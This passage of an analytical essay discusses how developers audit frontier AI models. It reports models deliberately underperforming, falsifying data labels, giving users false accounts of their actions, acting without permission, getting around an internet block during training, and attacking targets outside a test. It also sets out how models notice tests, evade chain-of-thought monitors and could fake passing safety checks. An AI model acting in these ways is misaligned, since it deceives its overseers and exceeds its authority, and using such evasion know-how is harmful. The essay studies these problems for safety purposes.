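Defenders also say the tools are mainly useful for suggesting ideas that an auditor can then test. That is fair in principle, and the agent found the bottled water this way. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data had paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

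The usual reply to complaints about planted objectives is that only planted objectives have a known answer. If an auditor examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the audit missed it. Marks and colleagues could count three successes out of four because they had planted the objective.

This is a good reason to run the games, though it has an exception. Karvonen's team had known answers without planting anything, because they could edit the prompt and see what changed. But that method works only if some edit isolates the cause. If a model behaves honestly because it suspects, without saying so, that it is being checked, there may be no clean way to remove the suspicion and compare its behavior.

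We can probably learn more from an auditor's failures in these games than from its successes. An auditor that misses an objective planted through brief extra training will probably also miss one that is spread more widely through the network. If it finds the planted objective, it may only have noticed traces of that training. The 22.2% success rate on the hardest of the 56 models is therefore a better guide than the best tool's 58% for a developer deciding how far to trust an audit.

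Researchers can make auditing games more realistic by planting objectives in different ways, including models with no planted objective, and not telling auditors how many models have one. They still won't learn how often an audit misses a goal that nobody planted. To calculate that, they would need a set of models known to have such goals, and finding those models is what the audits are for.

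## Frontier models tested before release

With rivals close behind, the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, can't wait for perfect auditing methods before deciding whether to release each new model. They explain most of these decisions in system cards. Several cards from 2026 report that models can often detect when they are being tested. The eight-year-old would have the same difficulty, because the adults would often be able to tell that they were being interviewed.

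### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it through the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A second model reads this reasoning and counts how often the first mentions that it may be in a test. The count is a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Researchers can also show a model some transcripts and ask which came from tests, but this measures what it can recognise when asked, not what it notices unprompted.

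*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes teaching models a set of written rules against deception and training them to reason about the rules before acting. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked that they were probably in a test, and in one experimental training run the share of samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made the models behave better, so some of the improvement may have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

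A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let *a* be the share of test samples in which the model is aware of the test, and suppose it never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at rate *m* when it is unaware, the test will show a rate of only

(1 − *a*) × *m*.

If *a* is 20.6%, the rate in ordinary use is about 1.26 times the rate in the test. If *a* is 50%, it is twice as high. A very small rate is usually still small when doubled, so the suspicion that models put into words can't by itself make the measured rate very misleading. Silent suspicion could make it far more misleading. If the model is aware of 99% of its tests and says so in half of them, the true rate is 100 times the measured one, but the researchers would think it was only twice as high.

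The percentages have risen since. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. At one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%.

Apollo's results on deception looked good. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.015%. That limit is low, but a million such tasks a day could still include 150 with false labels.

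But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, because the model was so often aware of the test and Apollo had so little time for testing. The limit of 0.015% applies to Astra's behaviour in Apollo's tests, and 20 million runs would only measure that behaviour more precisely.

### Making a test harder to recognise

One solution is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, removed the model's last turn from each conversation, and had Astra take that turn instead. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission.

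Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test. So these mentions don't explain why Astra had fewer serious flags.

OpenAI also showed another AI model the original record and the simulated one and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing, at least to that model. Astra may be better at spotting fakes.

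Researchers can also try to make the model less likely to recognize a test as one, without changing the test. They commonly record the network's activity on many prompts that look like tests and many that look ordinary, then subtract the ordinary average from the test average. The difference, *v*, is a rough direction for "this is a test". While the model works, they replace its activity *h* with *h* − *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change, and check whether the model behaves worse.

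Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that suppressing this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour and had little effect on others. This is fairly reassuring, because if the model had behaved well only because it knew that people were watching, suppressing that knowledge should have made a large difference. But the method may remove only part of the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and altering a network's activity can itself cause odd behaviour, as when auditors tried to make models more honest and got false confessions. A useful control is to subtract a random direction of the same size from the network's activity and see whether the model's behaviour still gets worse.

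A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra very hard simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the challenge. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

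Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, we learn much less from the results about how it would act outside the test. But AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated, before acting, that parts of their environment were simulated. So it seems unwise to excuse an attack because the model thought the target was fake.

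### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Most of these measurements depend on the chain of thought, as does much of the monitoring after release. The child in Cotra's story could similarly ask the candidates to think aloud. This helps as long as they say what actually drives their decisions.

OpenAI calls this property monitorability, and tests it by asking a monitor questions about what a model did and checking the answers. The score multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases.

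OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (2026) reported that monitorability had fallen since Sol. Astra tends to reason more briefly, and it leaves out or plays down evidence that a monitor needs. The gap narrowed on most tests when both models wrote at greater length. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. However, OpenAI has no plans to offer a version of Astra that doesn't reason.

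Astra is also much better than GPT-5.5 and Sol at controlling how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI gave the models problems with an extra instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Writing in lower case is harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for its own purposes. Until recently, models had too little control over their reasoning to do so.

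When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, including when it deliberately did badly on a test. It could not hide long, necessary reasoning inside text about something else, so tasks that require a lot of thought still leave traces. Monitors with access to its actions caught far more sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning, and a strict monitor with access to both missed very little. But OpenAI knew about the sabotage in these cases because it had told Astra to commit it.

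OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argued that the model's own alignment is the main protection, with monitoring as an extra layer, and that Astra had done better than Sol on the alignment tests. This argument is somewhat circular. In the simulation with 54,218 tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better.

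This can't explain all of the improvement, because other tests depended on what the models did. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting target next to cybersecurity problems that were almost impossible to solve. Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. The improvement in both kinds of test is probably real, but its size in the simulation is less certain than the 53% figure suggests.

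Lower monitorability also makes evaluation awareness harder to track. If the next model mentions tests in only 5% of its reasoning, it may be less suspicious than Astra, or it may just write down less of its suspicion. OpenAI has said that it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it hasn't published that limit.

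Even a working monitor has to alert someone who can act. On 20 September an experimental OpenAI model got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### Arguing that a model is not able to do harm

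If nobody can establish a model's goals, a developer can try to make an inability argument, which shows that the model couldn't do serious damage whatever its goals were. By the same reasoning, the eight-year-old could hire a Schemer who was too incompetent to steal the company.

Google DeepMind made the best-known argument of this kind about Gemini 2.5 Pro, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It covered use inside the company and went roughly like this:

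1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model under ordinary oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and would also need a basic understanding of its own situation.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.
3. So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The first step is *H* → (*S* and *A*), where *H* is harm, *S* is stealth and *A* is the model's awareness of its situation. The second step is (not *S*) or (not *A*). "Not *H*" follows logically from these two steps, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them. A developer who gives each step a 90% chance of being true can be at least 80% sure of the conclusion, because the chance that either step is false is at most 10% + 10% = 20%.

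In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six specialists reviewed the case. They praised DeepMind for publishing such a clear argument but objected to both of its steps.

DeepMind supported the first step by comparing AI models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be at least as skilled to do the same. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with permission to change the software caused the damage without needing stealth, because the usual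 checks missed the fault.

If a careless person can do that much damage under ordinary oversight, a malicious model with the same permissions might only need to pass off one change as a mistake. That would answer a possible objection from DeepMind that these were blunders, while its argument is about scheming models.

The comparison with employees has other problems. DeepMind did not say what the oversight would consist of, or whether "internal" meant a research team or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. An AI model can produce more than anyone can review, and its reviewers have the weaknesses that Mitchell and colleagues described. Copies of a model also tend to fail together. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of being a saboteur, the chance that two who check each other's work are both saboteurs is one in 10,000. For two copies of a model with the same 1% chance,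 it is about one in 100.

The second step depends on tests of stealth and awareness. The reviewers considered these moderately good evidence that Gemini could not do the particular tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model had performed as well as it could. This is a particular problem for tests of stealth, because a model stealthy enough to be dangerous might also be able to fail them on purpose without being caught.

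That worry was fairly remote for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model needs considerable skill to hide its abilities, and a developer who watches each generation improve has some chance of noticing when scores stop rising without a good reason. The worry is less remote for Astra, which can underperform undetected when OpenAI tells it to. An argument that such a model lacks an ability would need separate evidence that the model was trying.

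### Why the argument expires

An inability argument, unlike a proof in Lean, stops being valid once a model acquires the missing ability. The reviewers pointed out that DeepMind is actively trying to build some of the abilities that would defeat its own safety case. Every developer is doing the same, because a model that understands its own situation is a better assistant.

How long the argument lasts depends on the margin. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the dangerous level is *k* times the present one, there are *d* × log₂(*k*) months left. With a doubling time of four months and a dangerous level eight times higher, that is a year. If the tests underestimate the model by half, because the testers didn't get the best out of it or because it held back, the dangerous level is only four times higher and the argument lasts eight months. (All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody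 has a scale for stealth that is anything like this exact.)

DeepMind deals with the problem by setting alert thresholds below the dangerous level. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of testing will stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify in advance what behaviour would invalidate it, which seems a sensible requirement for any argument that holds only for a limited time.

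Their own review took about four person-months, spread over three months. Anthropic published system cards for new models on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, so a three-month review that began on the day of the first card would have ended after two more releases. A faster review may be possible, and a developer could bring the reviewers in before the model is finished.

Developers who argue that a model has good intentions may also have to rely on what it can't do. Two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 are that the company's alignment assessment found no dangerous goals, and that the model can't undermine that assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. The first claim depends on the second, since a clean result means little if the model could have faked it. So this argument for a model's good character also weakens as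 models become more capable, unless the tests improve at least as fast.

### Claude Opus 5.5, rated low risk and released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and cites Anthropic's August Risk Report for the reasons.

Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its instructions. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks, and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that the testing still had limits.

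Impossible tasks can expose false claims of success, as Apollo's did with GPT-5.5, and scenarios based on real incidents test for faults that models are known to have. The audit is good evidence about careless or overeager behaviour, which a model has no particular reason to hide, but it is much weaker evidence against a Schemer that recognises simulations.

When tested as an agent without Anthropic's usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result mainly concerns people misusing the model rather than the model's own goals, but it shows that a model can score best on one safety test and worst on another.

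Two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five kinds of task. It wanted to know whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic, and whether Opus 5.5 would do so now. METR said it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's statement that outside testing agreed with its own findings is also about research ability. The company had found that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its scientists and engineers. METR's work therefore supports a claim about what the model can't do, but not the rating for misalignment.

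METR was not paid for the work. It drafted its summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final version. This is a reasonable way to correct errors and protect secrets, but readers can't see what changed. METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment in some of the company's earlier risk reports, including the one on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stated that the company's most capable generally available model, Fable 5, posed a very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and raised no new concerns. By 1 September, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the risk from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved during its cybersecurity evaluations. Those evaluations were testing something other than alignment, yet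 they changed a rating that the company's alignment tests had supported.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* had already argued that the earlier rating of "very low" was more confident than the methods justified, though it didn't claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe. It praised Anthropic for being thorough and candid about its limits, but argued that some of the system card's reassuring conclusions rested on comparisons or tests that the company's own findings put in doubt.

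Comparing a model with earlier ones saves a lot of work, and it is fair if the earlier verdict was sound. But small changes can add up. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, none will look alarming next to its predecessor, but the last will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model the company originally assessed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 still presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment and includes another METR report on capabilities.

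### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved

Six days after the release of Opus 5.5, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

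The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users a false account of its actions. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name.

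It had also improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and the two changes may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make an agent push through obstacles and also respect limits. A limit can also be an obstacle to finishing a task, so training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may teach it to get past limits too.

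The press coverage mentions no outside evaluator who confirmed these results, and OpenAI had published no system card for the model. The public therefore has less information about the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed than about those that Opus 5.5 passed. The failure is still easier to believe, because OpenAI gave up a product launch a day before its annual developer conference and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in its own model. Like the boy in Mills and Keil's story who says that he lost the race, it was making a claim against its own interest. Anthropic may be just as honest, but a dishonest company would also say that its model was safe enough to sell.

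### Why a failure says more than a pass

A failed test is also stronger evidence about the model itself than a passed one. Suppose a model is equally likely to be trustworthy or deceptive before it is tested. A trustworthy model would fail the test 1% of the time. A deceptive one is usually careful, so it would fail only 10% of the time.

| Result | Trustworthy | Deceptive | Chance that the model is trustworthy |
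|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Fail | 1% | 10% | 9% |

As with the child's tests, a pass barely changes the odds, but a failure changes them by a factor of ten. This is true of any test that most candidates pass, and models that are nearly ready for release tend to pass their developers' safety tests. A pass can be very strong evidence on other kinds of test, as 20 right answers in a row about the two graphs were.

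Another, simpler reason is that one failure proves the model sometimes behaves badly, at least under those conditions, while no number of passes can prove that it never will. A Schemer that wants to be released also has good reason to fake a pass and usually none to fake a failure. The main exception is a test of dangerous abilities, where a poor score gets the model released.

A failed test doesn't reveal its cause. GPT-6.1 Astra may have misreported its actions because it wanted to mislead people, because its training had rewarded confident reports, or because it lost track of what it had done. All three might produce the same test results. The first would be much more worrying than the others, though a model whose faults are this visible is probably not a very good Schemer.

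OpenAI plans to find out what made the model worse and to keep improving it. If it finds the cause and removes it, a later pass will be evidence that the fault is gone. If it instead tries different training until a version passes, the pass will be much weaker evidence. Suppose every version still has the fault, but each has an independent 30% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

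### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders had far less time and access than the developers did. The table shows what four groups had to work with.

| Who | Model | Access | What they examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ten business days | Ability to do AI research |
| Apollo Research | GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | Deception and sabotage |
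| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | The model in simulated settings, including its reasoning | Attacks on forbidden targets, sabotage of safety research |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published documents and limited contact with DeepMind | Whether the argument holds |

Apollo drew no firm conclusion, partly because it had only three days. The reviewers of DeepMind's case couldn't tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research.

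In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it described as its first model since Amodei's proposal. But the testers it named worked on the finished model only briefly, and METR did so through the same kind of connection that customers use.

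Embedded evaluators could help most with questions that no test of a finished model can answer. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argued that tests of a product are never enough where a failure could be severe. Aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how an organisation works, such as how it designs its tests and who can stop a project. An evaluator inside OpenAI could find out why it took two and a half hours to stop a training run after the alarm, which access to the model alone would not reveal.

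Evaluators working inside Anthropic would still face the same capability gap as its staff, so they would be no better at working out a Schemer's real motives. After a year of working with the staff, they may also come to share their assumptions. Their independence would depend partly on who pays them, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and whether they can delay a release or only comment on it.

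The greatest benefit may be that they could count how many versions the company tried. An outsider who sees only one finished model pass can't tell whether it was the first version or the fifth, and by the arithmetic above, that makes a large difference to how far the pass can be trusted.
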